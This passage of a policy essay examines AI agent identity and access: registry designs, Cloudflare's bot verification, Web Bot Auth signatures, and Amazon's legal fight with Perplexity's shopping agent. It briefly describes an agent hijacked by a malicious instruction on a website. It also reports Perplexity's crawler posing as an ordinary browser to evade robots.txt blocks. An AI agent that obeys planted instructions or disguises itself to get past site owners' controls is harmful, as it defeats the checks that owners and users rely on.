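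None of these grounds concerns an agent's conduct, which limits the authority's discretion much as ICANN's narrow mission limits ICANN. But the authority could still make mistakes. Suppose the travel company merges with another, the domain's registration details change, and the authority wrongly concludes that a stranger has taken over. Revocation is permanent, so the company would have to register again, and booking sites might turn its agent away in the meantime. The draft describes no appeal process. Courtney and colleagues list "dispute arbitration" among the subjects of a future paper on governance.

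The draft also allows one organisation to run both the registration authority and the log that is supposed to expose its errors. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge the risk and suggest publishing fingerprints of the log on an independent ledger. That would reveal tampering with old entries, but not whether a revocation had been fair.

Under DNSid, only the owner can revoke an agent's identity, so a developer need not worry that a registration authority will do so. A hotel cheated by an agent can get the agent's identity revoked only by persuading the owner. But a registrar or registry can suspend the domain, which also removes the DNSid record. Ihsanullah relies on the domain system's existing procedures for such disputes, though ICANN's Independent Review Process would not help a developer whose domain was suspended under a registry's own policy.

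Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, proposes a third arrangement, modelled on the three tiers of the DNS. A governance authority would set policy, a single registry would keep the master list, and competing registrars would enrol agents. Drake avoids domain names because they expire and can pass to someone else. The strongest identities would depend on a physical security chip, with at most one identity per chip. A fraudster who wanted 10,000 such identities would need 10,000 chips, whereas new domain names cost a few dollars each. Agents without a chip could still register at a lower level of assurance.

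Nobody in Drake's system could revoke an identity. If a registrar lost its accreditation, its agents could move to another registrar and keep their identifiers. This would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but a known fraudster would also keep their identity permanently, and each website would have to decide whether to refuse it.

| | Agent Name Service | DNSid | Drake's registry |
|---|---|---|---|
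| Who confirms the identity | A registration authority | The owner, by signing the record | An accredited registrar |
| Main evidence | Control of a domain | The owner's signature and domain | A security chip, at the highest levels |
| Who can revoke it | The registration authority | The owner | Nobody |
| What a developer can do if cut off by mistake | Register again | Dispute the loss of the domain | Move to another registrar |

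Drake's proposal, like DNSid, is an individual's draft. It would bring back the problem the US government faced in 1998, because somebody would have to choose the first governance authority, and agent developers would have no obvious reason to accept that choice.

### Private building and public supervision

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, expects companies to build most such systems without being told to. Chan argues that customers prefer agents they can control, so developers will offer spending limits and undo functions. Websites want sales from honest agents and protection from dishonest ones, so they will want ways to tell them apart. Companies and individual engineers published at least five competing designs for agent identity between May 2025 and October 2026, which supports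 Chan's prediction so far.

Chan is less sure that these systems will work equally well for everyone. A company could secretly exempt favoured agents from a filter or give them faster service, and it would have more reason to do so if it sold its own agents. Companies could also keep their systems incompatible to lock in customers. And they have little incentive to guard against failures that affect many businesses at once. If several businesses used the same company's agent to manage their inventory, one malicious instruction on a supplier's website could hijack the agent at all of them. Chan notes that US regulators standardised trading halts in stock markets only after the crash of 1987.

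Chan recommends that governments open their identity systems so that agents can present official IDs. Governments would also watch for favouritism and incompatibility, and intervene further only if evidence of harm emerges. Waiting for evidence is sensible where a regulator can easily reverse a bad outcome, but identity systems become harder to replace as more businesses adopt them. By the time a regulator had proof of favouritism, thousands of sites might depend on the system responsible. Verisign's contract for .com shows how hard it can be to restore competition later.

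ANS and DNSid are already somewhat incompatible because they use different records and checks. An owner can publish both kinds of record under the same domain, so for now the incompatibility mainly creates extra work.

Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues propose building legal safeguards into the protocols through a five-layer "distributed legal infrastructure". Each agent would have a non-transferable identity and built-in constraints on its reasoning. Decentralised bodies would settle disputes, insurance and other market mechanisms would discourage harmful conduct, and portable institutional rules would let different legal systems work together.

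The dispute bodies would fill ANS's most obvious gap. But somebody would still have to appoint the adjudicators and decide which law they applied, and a ruling enforced by software would bind only people who used that software. The rule on transfers would also be awkward for any system based on domain names, because owners sell them every day.

Chan better explains who will build these systems, but Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues are more convincing about what the systems will leave out. A limited version of their proposal would not need a new legal order. The ANS steering committee could require every registration authority to give notice, reasons and an independent review before permanently revoking an identity, except in emergencies.

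Public standards bodies have done less so far. In the United States, NIST asked for public input in early 2026 on how to secure AI agents, but the request imposes no obligations. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, which an operator can do without proving who it is. Courtney and colleagues cite both as signs that verifiable agent identity will become mandatory, but this evidence does not strongly support that prediction. The proposed AI AGENT Act would give NIST a larger role, and its preference for existing protocols would favor whichever private standard was most widely used by then. China has moved faster, issuing a national standard on agent connectivity in June.

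### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

Ihsanullah stresses that DNSid is voluntary, because owners need not publish records and websites need not ask for them. But if enough websites ask, owners will have little choice but to publish them, and Chan thinks platforms might well block agents that do not identify themselves.

Suppose a developer's agent makes 1,000 bookings a month and earns 2 euros on each, while registration and the extra work on every software update cost 500 euros a month. If sites that require registration account for 100 of those bookings, the developer would lose only 200 euros by staying out, so it has no reason to join. Above 250 bookings, it would lose more by staying out than it would spend on registering. As more developers join, a site that requires registration turns away fewer customers, so more sites can require it without losing much business. Eventually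 almost every developer has to register, although nobody has made a rule that binds them all.

Email has already gone through something similar. DMARC lets the owner of a domain publish a DNS record specifying how mail services should handle messages that fail an identity check. It was voluntary for more than a decade, but in 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring it from bulk senders. A newsletter publisher could then refuse only by giving up its readers on Gmail and Yahoo. The change reduced forged mail, and neither company needed a legislature's permission. *ApertoID* (2026), another draft standard for agents, copies DMARC's arrangement and includes a record for enforcement policy.

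Once large sites require ANS, a developer's ability to leave one registration authority will depend on how many others those sites accept. The draft allows any organisation to become a registration authority, but a site can check an identity certificate only if it has installed the root certificate behind it. A new authority is therefore useless to developers until sites install its root certificate. Courtney and colleagues propose that a standards body eventually oversee the authorities, modelled on the CA/Browser Forum, in which browser makers and certificate companies set the rules for website certificates. Agent developers would need seats on such a body to have a real say in which authorities are accepted.

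DNSid avoids that bottleneck because it works with any domain, but a developer's track record stays with the old name when an agent moves to a new one. Ihsanullah treats the agent's resulting lack of history as a useful warning to others. A developer with five good years under one .info name would therefore be about as tied to it as a long-established charity is to its .org address. Under ANS, scoring services could partly solve this by using a company's official identification number to combine its records across domains. Drake's identifiers would survive a change of registrar, but developers could not take them to a rival registry because Drake's system allows only one.

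## Cloudflare's approval of bots and agents

A hotel can use ANS and DNSid to find out who registered an agent, but it still has to decide whether to let the agent in. Many sites leave much of that decision to Cloudflare, an American company that speeds up websites and shields them from attack. *Your site, your rules*, written by Cloudflare employees Lee and Becker in July 2026, puts the company's share at more than 20% of web domains and calls the loss of trusted status across all of them "a deterrent with teeth". By threatening bots and agents with that loss, Cloudflare is ruling in Buchanan and Keohane's sense.

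### The filter and robots.txt

A site that uses Cloudflare points its domain name at Cloudflare's servers, so every request from a browser or an agent arrives there first. Cloudflare can answer with a stored copy of the page, pass the request on to the site's server, test whether the visitor is human, or refuse the request. If it refuses the traveller's booking agent, the request never reaches the hotel's server.

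The older way to keep bots out is robots.txt, a plain text file that a site publishes for crawlers, the programs that fetch pages automatically. These two lines ask a crawler called MyBadBot to stay away from the whole site:

```
User-agent: MyBadBot
Disallow: /
```

Each site has its own robots.txt file, but the file cannot block crawlers, and each crawler's operator decides whether to obey it. The convention is about 30 years old and became an official internet standard in 2022, according to *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* (Hogg and Hwang, 2025).

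Obeying robots.txt was easy when search engines copied pages and sent visitors back, because both sides gained. AI companies send far fewer visitors. Daniliants' *Cloudflare's managed robots.txt and ad-aware AI bot blocking* gives Cloudflare's figures for June 2025, when Google crawled about 14 pages for each visitor it referred, OpenAI 1,700 and Anthropic 73,000. Only 37% of the 10,000 most popular domains had a robots.txt file. A filter can block crawlers that ignore the file, but it also moves decisions about access from thousands of separate sites and crawler operators towards one company.

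### How Web Bot Auth works

A filter can treat honest agents differently only if it can recognise them. Sites used to rely on the name a bot gives in its User-Agent header, which anyone can copy, and on lists of the internet addresses its operator uses. Cloudflare pointed out in May 2025 that several services may share one address, and that addresses change when a company moves its systems. It proposed that bots and agents instead sign their requests using an existing standard for signed web messages, a method now called Web Bot Auth.

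Adapted to the Lisbon hotel, Cloudflare's sample request looks roughly like this, with a shortened signature:

```
GET /rooms?nights=3 HTTP/1.1
Host: hotel.example
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 Chrome/113.0.0 BookingAgent/2.1
Signature-Agent: "https://booking.example.com"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1790000000; expires=1790000300;
  keyid="ba3e64=="; tag="web-bot-auth"
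Signature: sig=:abc==:
```

The travel company and the hotel's filter go through four steps:

1. The company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public one to anybody who asks.
2. It puts the public key in a directory, a small file at a standard address on booking.example.com.
3. Before sending a request, the agent uses the private key to sign the hotel's domain name, the location of the directory and the details in the Signature-Input line.
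4. The filter fetches the directory, finds the key with the matching identifier and checks the signature. The check fails if somebody without the private key made the signature, if the agent made it for another site, or if the 300 seconds have run out.

The sample signature doesn't cover the page the agent asks for, so anyone who intercepted it could attach it to a different request to the same hotel until it expired. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, asks for a common defence against such reuse, for example a code that works only once.

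A valid signature proves that the request came from whoever controls the keys at booking.example.com. It does not show which traveller the agent is working for, or that the traveller agreed to the price. It also does not oblige the hotel to admit the agent, and a hotel that prefers direct bookings could turn away a verified one. In the *Verified agents* documentation from Edge Network, a smaller provider, the reply to a signature check has one field for whether the agent is verified and another for the site's policy on it.

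Sites can run the check on their own servers, without Cloudflare, using code it has published. Shopify, Visa and the hosting company Vercel have also implemented the protocol. Verification is therefore fairly open, and Cloudflare's power comes instead from its list of approved bots and the settings that determine what approval gets a bot.

### From blocking by default to exceptions for Google

Cloudflare offered a one-click block on AI bots in 2024, and more than a million customers had turned it on by July 2025, according to Daniliants. That month Cloudflare made blocking the default for new domains. Enterprise AI World's *Cloudflare Rolls Out Setting to Automatically Block AI Companies* reports that owners could allow the crawlers at any time. Cloudflare also launched a marketplace where sites could charge the crawlers. The chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast called the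 change "a game-changer for publishers".

Cloudflare gave agents their own category, "signed agents", in August 2025. Lee's *The age of agents* defines them as agents that end users generally direct, that run on a platform which signs their requests with Web Bot Auth, and that comply with Cloudflare's policy. The first members were ChatGPT agent, Goose (from the payments company Block), Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare's own Browser Rendering, a service that runs web browsers for software, joined the same day.

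In July 2026 Cloudflare merged signed agents into its older list of "Verified" bots. Verified bots had previously been let through by default, but the label now only makes a bot eligible, and whether it gets in depends on the site's settings for three kinds of traffic: *Search* (building an index), *Training* (collecting material for AI models) and *Agent* (acting for a person in real time). Lee and Becker wrote that bots without the label were still blocked by default.

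Cloudflare also announced new defaults for 15 September, but revised them before they took effect. Lee's *Say it once* sets out the August version.

| Default for new sites | Search | Training | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 plan | Allow | Block on pages with ads | Block on pages with ads |
| August revision, owner says the site earns money from ads | Allow | Disallow | No default block mentioned |
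| August revision, all other sites | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The July plan could have hurt the Lisbon hotel's agent customers if the hotel's pages carried advertisements, because Cloudflare would have blocked agents from those pages by default. In August, Cloudflare left the decision to the site owner. Some newspapers, including Gulf News in Lacsina's *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today*, still described the July defaults on the day the change was due.

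Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and AI training. Under Cloudflare's July plan, a site that blocked training would have blocked all three crawlers and lost its place in search results. In September Cloudflare added a milder setting, "Disallow AI Training", which writes a request not to train into the site's robots.txt file but still admits any dual-purpose crawler that Cloudflare labels "Accountable". Rijo (2026) notes in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that the setting blocks the training crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI outright.

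To keep access under the August rules, the operator of a mixed crawler had to honour no-training requests in robots.txt, let sites opt out of AI summaries, report which pages it had made available for training, and show publicly that refusing training did not hurt a site's search ranking. These conditions are sensible, but Microsoft's crawler already has the label even though, according to Rijo, Microsoft does not expect to support the new robots.txt rule until early 2027. Cloudflare would probably not be as patient with a small company that promised to obey robots.txt next year. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the arrangement as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft, so three of the companies it governs had some part in it.

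A practical defence of the exception is that few sites can do without appearing in Google's search results, so a strict rule would have pushed many owners into allowing training. But the exception also means that a crawler's treatment depends partly on how much sites need its operator.

### The dispute with Perplexity

On 4 August 2025, in its best-known removal, Cloudflare took the AI search company Perplexity off its list of verified bots and began blocking what it described as disguised crawling. Cloudflare's engineers had registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, and had used robots.txt to tell all bots to keep out. When they asked Perplexity about the domains, it gave detailed answers about their content. Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, a crawler disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser visited instead, using IP addresses Perplexity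 had not published. It attributed three to six million such requests a day to Perplexity. In the same test, ChatGPT's bot read robots.txt and stopped crawling.

Perplexity replied in a blog post called *Agents or Bots?* that Cloudflare had mistaken its assistant for a crawler. It said the assistant fetches a page when a user asks a question and does not store the page to train models. It also said most of the disputed traffic came from other customers of Browserbase, a company whose remote browsers Perplexity used for fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

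The test on unpublished domains is good evidence that Perplexity's service fetched pages whose owner had refused all bots. Perplexity does not really deny this in its first answer, but argues that robots.txt should not apply because a person's browser ignores the file and an assistant does the same job. That position is respectable. Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's shopping agent raises a related question about whose permission an agent needs. Perplexity's second answer is about volume, which outsiders could not settle because Cloudflare held the traffic data and Perplexity held the records of its own use.

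If Browserbase had been signing its traffic, Cloudflare could have told whether the disputed requests came from Browserbase, though not which customer had sent them. Browserbase joined the signed agents later that month. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) describes Amazon's plan to replace the single key used by AgentCore, its platform for running agents, with one for each customer. A site could then refuse one customer's agents and still admit the others.

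Cloudflare made the accusation, gathered the evidence and imposed the penalty, and Perplexity could not appeal to a neutral body. Cloudflare's current policy requires Verified agents as well as crawlers to obey robots.txt, which settles the argument about assistants against Perplexity. The policy page still gives "Perplexity-User" as an example under older categories, but that text may be outdated and does not show that Cloudflare has relisted Perplexity.

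### Criteria, notice and appeal in 2026

Cloudflare publishes its conditions for approval in *Verified bots*. An operator must identify its bot reliably, through Web Bot Auth, published IP addresses or a similar method. The bot must also obey robots.txt, keep to a reasonable rate of requests, and not attack sites or evade their owners' preferences. The older *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, which kept out small developers. The 2026 text no longer contains that threshold.

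Developers apply through a form in Cloudflare's dashboard and can track their application there. If Cloudflare rejects it, the dashboard now gives the reason. An earlier version of the page told applicants to ask Cloudflare's support staff for it. The change is an improvement because developers who know what was wrong can correct it and apply again.

Removal has fewer safeguards. Cloudflare's examples of breaches include sending traffic that does not match the bot's stated purpose and leaving a security flaw unpatched. Another is an attacker breaking into the service's addresses, which can happen to a careful operator. Cloudflare may also remove all of an organisation's bots if it breaks the policy repeatedly, or follows it with one bot while breaking it with another. That closes a loophole, but a large company's harmless monitoring tool could lose access because of what its crawler did.

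The policy does not guarantee a warning before removal or a chance to answer the evidence, and it describes no appeal or independent review. Cloudflare may well warn operators in practice, and during an attack it has good reason to act before giving a warning. Suppose the travel company's agent suddenly makes ten times its usual number of requests because a competitor's website has failed and travellers are rebooking. Cloudflare could reasonably slow the agent down at once, but it could wait a few days to hear the company's explanation before deciding whether to remove the agent's Verified status.

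### One company as arbiter

Hogg and Hwang of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argue that Cloudflare's policies become internet policy for much of the web. They object that Cloudflare updates its block list on its own authority and without public oversight. They say that more than 80% of sites that use a reverse proxy, the kind of intermediary described above, use Cloudflare. They also write that more than 82% of the web uses Cloudflare to detect bots, which can't be right if only a fifth of sites are behind it. The figure appears to be Cloudflare's share of the bot-detection market.

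Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in agents, since it hosts them, rents them browsers, sells search tools built for them and handles their payments to websites. Hogg and Hwang ask whether a new crawler that competed with a Cloudflare partner would end up on the block list. They give no example, and Cloudflare's treatment of its own browser service, Browser Rendering, is some evidence against it. Cloudflare gives the service's traffic the lowest possible score, which marks it as certainly automated for customers who buy its bot management. Still, Browser Rendering was in the signed agents category from the first day, and nobody outside Cloudflare can compare how the company handles applications from partners and rivals.

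Nemethi argues that new and specialised agents start at a disadvantage if the widely accepted sign of a good agent depends on one network's list. He leads the non-profit that has since applied to run .agent, so he is promoting a different way to identify agents, but a simple calculation supports his point. Suppose an agent needs five websites to plan a trip, and each has a 20% chance of using Cloudflare, matching Cloudflare's share of the web generally. The chance that none of the five uses Cloudflare is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. If every Cloudflare site refused the agent, it would fail on about two trips in three.

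Lee and Becker acknowledge part of this problem, writing that their system of trust might not extend beyond users "who can afford to be identifiable" and that small sources of traffic need privacy. One response is a scheme called PACT, which Cloudflare announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A site that already knows a customer can vouch for them with an anonymous token, which the customer's agent can present to other sites. This could help a new agent whose users have accounts at established sites, though it gives those sites influence over who looks trustworthy.

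Cloudflare generally replies that it supplies tools and the sites decide. In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, Galilee, Papper and Galloni call Cloudflare a "neutral, high-performance layer" and "one option, not the whole stack". They add that the standards are open and that Cloudflare's own products get no privileged access. Anyone may publish a registry, which is a plain list of the web addresses of agents' keys. A university could keep one for research agents and a hotel association one for booking agents, and a site could import both.

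How far owners decide for themselves depends on how many change the default settings, and Cloudflare does not appear to have published that number. Rijo reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training and under 1% block search. In September 2025, Cloudflare (2025) counted more than 3.8 million domains using its ready-made robots.txt to refuse training. Many sites therefore have a restrictive setting, but these figures don't measure how many owners chose it, because some will have accepted the default when they signed up. The small share that blocks search could also reflect either defaults or choice, since search is allowed by default and most owners want it.

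Cloudflare's own conduct suggests that defaults matter a great deal. *Cloudflare’s AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reported that Cloudflare's July plan covered existing free customers who had never chosen a setting. Cloudflare would probably not have included them if nearly everyone had chosen one. According to Rijo, when the September change came, Cloudflare turned existing blocks on training into the milder robots.txt rule. This changed what "block" meant for owners who had already set or accepted it, though most of them probably preferred the new version because it kept them in Google's results.

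Site owners' control over agents also depends on their Cloudflare plan. Every customer can set a policy for agents as a class, but the rule field that identifies agents serving many users requires an Enterprise plan with bot management, according to Cloudflare's *cf.bot_management.signed_agent*. A hotel chain on that plan can therefore write finer rules than a family hotel on the free plan.

The open registries are a good idea, but there is little evidence of their use. Cloudflare publishes its own and has released a demonstration that imports several at once, but there seem to be no figures on how many sites rely on registries published by others. When Cloudflare proposed the format in October 2025, it was still working on letting its bot management read such lists. A rival registry helps at sites that do their own checking or use a provider such as Edge Network. It does much less for a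 developer whom Cloudflare has rejected, unless Cloudflare's customers can substitute that registry for the Verified list. If they could make that change with one click, including on the free plan, the claim that Cloudflare is only one option would be much stronger.

The hotel also has an exit option that the developer of the booking agent lacks. It can switch to another filter with some effort, whereas the developer has to get through whichever filter each hotel picks.

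### Safeguards and competition law

ICANN gives someone it has harmed more formal protection than Cloudflare does. A rejected applicant for a domain can take ICANN to independent review, while a developer removed from Cloudflare's list can only contact support or apply again. But ICANN's remedies are slow, and an agent developer could be out of business before a ruling came. Cloudflare can correct a mistake the same day if it wants to, and it revised its unpopular July defaults within eight weeks. Its customers can also leave, while a registry cannot leave ICANN without leaving the DNS root. Cloudflare could close most of the gap in protection without copying ICANN's arbitration if it gave notice of removals, shared the evidence and let an outside reviewer decide disputed cases within a week or two.

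No competition authority appears to have acted against Cloudflare over its treatment of bots and agents. Cloudflare's market share would interest an authority, but a developer who complained would have to show that Cloudflare had blocked it, and Cloudflare would answer that its customers had made that choice. The evidence on defaults would then matter a good deal, because it bears on who decided to block the developer.

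The authorities have paid more attention to Google. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has designated the company under its digital markets powers. Cloudflare notes that the designation covers Google's AI summaries and lets the authority impose binding rules on how Google crawls websites. Cloudflare has urged the authority to give publishers a real way to refuse AI uses of their content, arguing that they have little choice when Google handles 90% of British searches. Agent developers could make a similar argument about Cloudflare if most of the sites they needed came to rely on its list.

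## Amazon's court case against Perplexity's shopping agent

Amazon writes its own rules for the agents that visit its store, and in November 2025 it sued Perplexity to enforce them. Cloudflare had dropped Perplexity from its list of verified bots three months earlier. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. For example, a user could ask it to find the best price on a 24-pack of toilet paper and order it.

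### Amazon's terms and Perplexity's answer

Amazon's terms of service require agents to identify themselves, for instance in the User-Agent header, and to keep to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026). The restriction to public pages effectively bans agents from buying, because the checkout page is behind a login. The identification rule makes that ban easier to enforce, since Amazon can block agents that identify themselves.

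SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Amazon had asked Perplexity to stop using agents in its store about a year before the lawsuit, and that Perplexity agreed but started again with Comet. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter. When those failed, it sued on 4 November.

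Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, so if a customer may log in and buy toilet paper, the software they choose may too. In court, Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in a shopper's address and card details at checkout. Amazon compared agents to delivery and travel services, which tell a business who they are and accept its refusal. Each comparison fits part of what Comet does. Like Safari's autofill, Comet's assistant works inside the customer's own browser, but it also decides which pages to open and which buttons to press.

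### The injunction and the appeal

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon's request for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant before any trial. In a passage quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*, she found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user’s permission but without authorization by Amazon". She also thought the question was close.

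The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended it the week it was due to start (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). In its appeal, Perplexity argued that Amazon's claims were weak, that Chesney had merged several separate legal tests into one, and that she should have made Amazon post a bond. At the hearing in June, one of the judges worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the ban under a law passed decades before such agents existed (Riley, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*, 2026).

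On 4 August the three judges vacated the injunction. Two weeks later Amazon petitioned for a rehearing, arguing that the judges should have deferred to Chesney's findings of fact and that their ruling weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court denied the petition on 10 September.

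### Who "accesses" a computer

Amazon had sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. The CFAA carries criminal penalties but also lets victims sue. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) lists what a company must prove: that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer, did so without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The appeal depended on the first element, intentional access.

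The judges started with what happens when a Comet user sends the assistant shopping:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers work out the next step and send instructions back.
4. The assistant follows them in the browser, which contacts Amazon again if it needs another page.

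The clearest account of these steps came from the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. The judges found this account consistent with how both companies described their systems. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted "accessing" a computer as entering it. The judges in Amazon's case held that, on these facts, Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The assistant did not access them either, they reasoned, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the assistant is a tool, however advanced. They therefore treated the user as the one who accessed the computers, and the user had an Amazon account and permission to use it.

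The judges gave two further reasons, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). First, courts must read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and Amazon's reading could have made ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Comet gain access. Second, Congress had aimed the law at hackers. The California claim failed too, because that state's statute defines access more broadly but still requires a person who gains access or causes it.

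### *Power Ventures* and the problem of remote control

The hardest precedent for Perplexity was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same court decided in 2016. Power ran a website that brought a person's social media accounts together, and Facebook users gave it their passwords. Power carried on after Facebook told it to stop. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the case established that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have consented to it. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then arrives at the bank with a shotgun, whom the bank may turn away despite the friend's permission.

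Amazon's facts look similar, since it had sent a letter, Perplexity had carried on, and Perplexity could point only to its users' consent. The 2026 judges distinguished the earlier case because that court had focused on authorisation and assumed, with little analysis, that Power itself had accessed Facebook's computers. They found Comet closer to the browser extension in a later case, *Meta v. BrandTotal*. That extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's machine, though the judges accepted that Comet's assistant was more active.

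Amazon's best objection is that Perplexity's servers choose every click after the user gives a single instruction. Calling the assistant a tool does not settle whether the user or Perplexity is using it at that point. If a tenant let in a robot that a locksmith was steering by radio, few people would say that only the tenant had entered the building. The court's answer depends on which machine sends the request to Amazon, and a developer can choose that when it designs the product. A travel company whose booking agent runs on the traveller's laptop would probably escape liability under this ruling. If the same agent ran on the company's servers, a court might well decide the other way, even though the hotel would see no difference in the agent's behaviour.

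The judges were probably right about the CFAA. A criminal law is a poor way to decide who may shop with what software, and Congress can write a better one. But where a request originates is a poor measure of who is responsible for what an agent does. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy (2026), expects courts to look more closely at how much a software provider does for its users. Past some "undefined and currently invisible line", the provider would become the one who acts. He thinks that could lead to inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

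### What the courts have still to decide

The judges predicted, on an early record, that Amazon would probably lose under two statutes. They wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and limited the holding to how Comet worked on Amazon's site. Rijo's article goes further than the judges did when it describes retailers as facing agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar".

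In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon took up that suggestion on 21 September by filing an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If the statement was about which machines contact Amazon, and Amazon can prove it was false, the factual basis of the August ruling would be in doubt. No court appears to have ruled on the new complaint yet.

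Together, Wilson Sonsini and Ropes & Gray name several legal theories that the ruling left available to website owners. The last column is an assessment of where each theory might fail against Perplexity.

| Claim | What Amazon would have to show | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Perplexity accepted Amazon's terms and broke them | The terms are mainly a contract with shoppers |
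| Interference with contract | Perplexity knowingly caused shoppers to break the terms | Perplexity would say the shoppers chose to use Comet |
| Trespass to chattels (harm to another's movable property) | Comet's visits impaired Amazon's computers | An agent buying one item burdens them little more than a person does |
| Evading technical protection of copyrighted works | Perplexity got round a barrier that guards such works | Amazon mostly wants to guard accounts and a checkout |

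Breach-of-contract claims are still a serious threat. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit in 2022 that collecting public LinkedIn profiles was not hacking. Later that year, a trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

Amazon could also act against its customers. If it is the user who accesses the store, then the user breaks its terms by sending an agent. Amazon is unlikely to sue people over ordinary purchases, but it could close their accounts. Goldman worries that if websites put up more barriers of this kind, people will run legal risks whenever they fail to check whether a site permits the software they use. He also sees the case for Amazon, which had stated its wishes clearly. Site owners need the power to fend off attacks, but they will claim more power than that requires.

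### Freedom from liability and a right of entry

Perplexity won freedom from one kind of lawsuit, at least for now, but it did not win a right to enter Amazon's store, because the Ninth Circuit placed no duty on Amazon to let it in. Lawyers have distinguished this kind of freedom from a right since Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist, set out the difference in 1913. For example, a passer-by is free to read a newspaper through a newsagent's window, but the newsagent is also free to pull down the blind. The passer-by would have a right to read it only if the newsagent had a duty to leave the blind up.

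Within ten days of losing its petition, Amazon blocked another company's agent without needing a judge's permission. On the evening of Sunday 20 September, it began blocking Muse, the personal agent that Meta had launched that month, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Shoppers saw a popup saying that access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Constantin reports that Amazon objected because Muse did not identify itself and seemed to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see users' passwords. According to *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026), Amazon could not use robots.txt because Muse gave no name for the file to list. Amazon evidently recognised Muse some other way.

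A platform can therefore keep a private rule on agents after losing the law that used to support it, but it will enforce the rule differently. Amazon's technical blocks had failed to keep Comet out in 2025, so a platform in its position has reason to test visitors more aggressively, and human shoppers will sometimes fail the tests. Developers, in turn, have reason to make their agents look more human. Large companies such as Meta can afford to continue this contest for longer than a start-up can. A court at least hears both sides before it makes an order, whereas a platform's filter can block an agent without its developer being heard.

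European banking law shows what a right of entry requires. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, a bank must let a regulated payment or account-information service reach a customer's online payment account if the customer agrees, and it cannot require the service to sign a contract with it first. The service must identify itself to the bank. The bank may refuse access only for objective, documented reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent use, and it must report the refusal to a regulator. The directive thus combines the identification that Amazon wants with the customer choice of software that Perplexity wants. It does not apply to shops, but in the United States the proposed AI AGENT Act would create a comparable duty for large platforms.

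### Rules written by a competitor

Amazon has its own agent, Alexa for Shopping. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reported in May that it would answer searches in the store by default. MLex's *Perplexity AI says Amazon trying to weaponize CFAA to stifle AI competition* (2026) reported that Perplexity told the appeals court Amazon was protecting this business and its ability to show shoppers advertisements. SiliconANGLE put the advertising revenue at risk in the tens of billions of dollars. One of Amazon's complaints about Muse, that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, lends some support to Perplexity's charge, because this harms Amazon's sales methods more than anyone's security.

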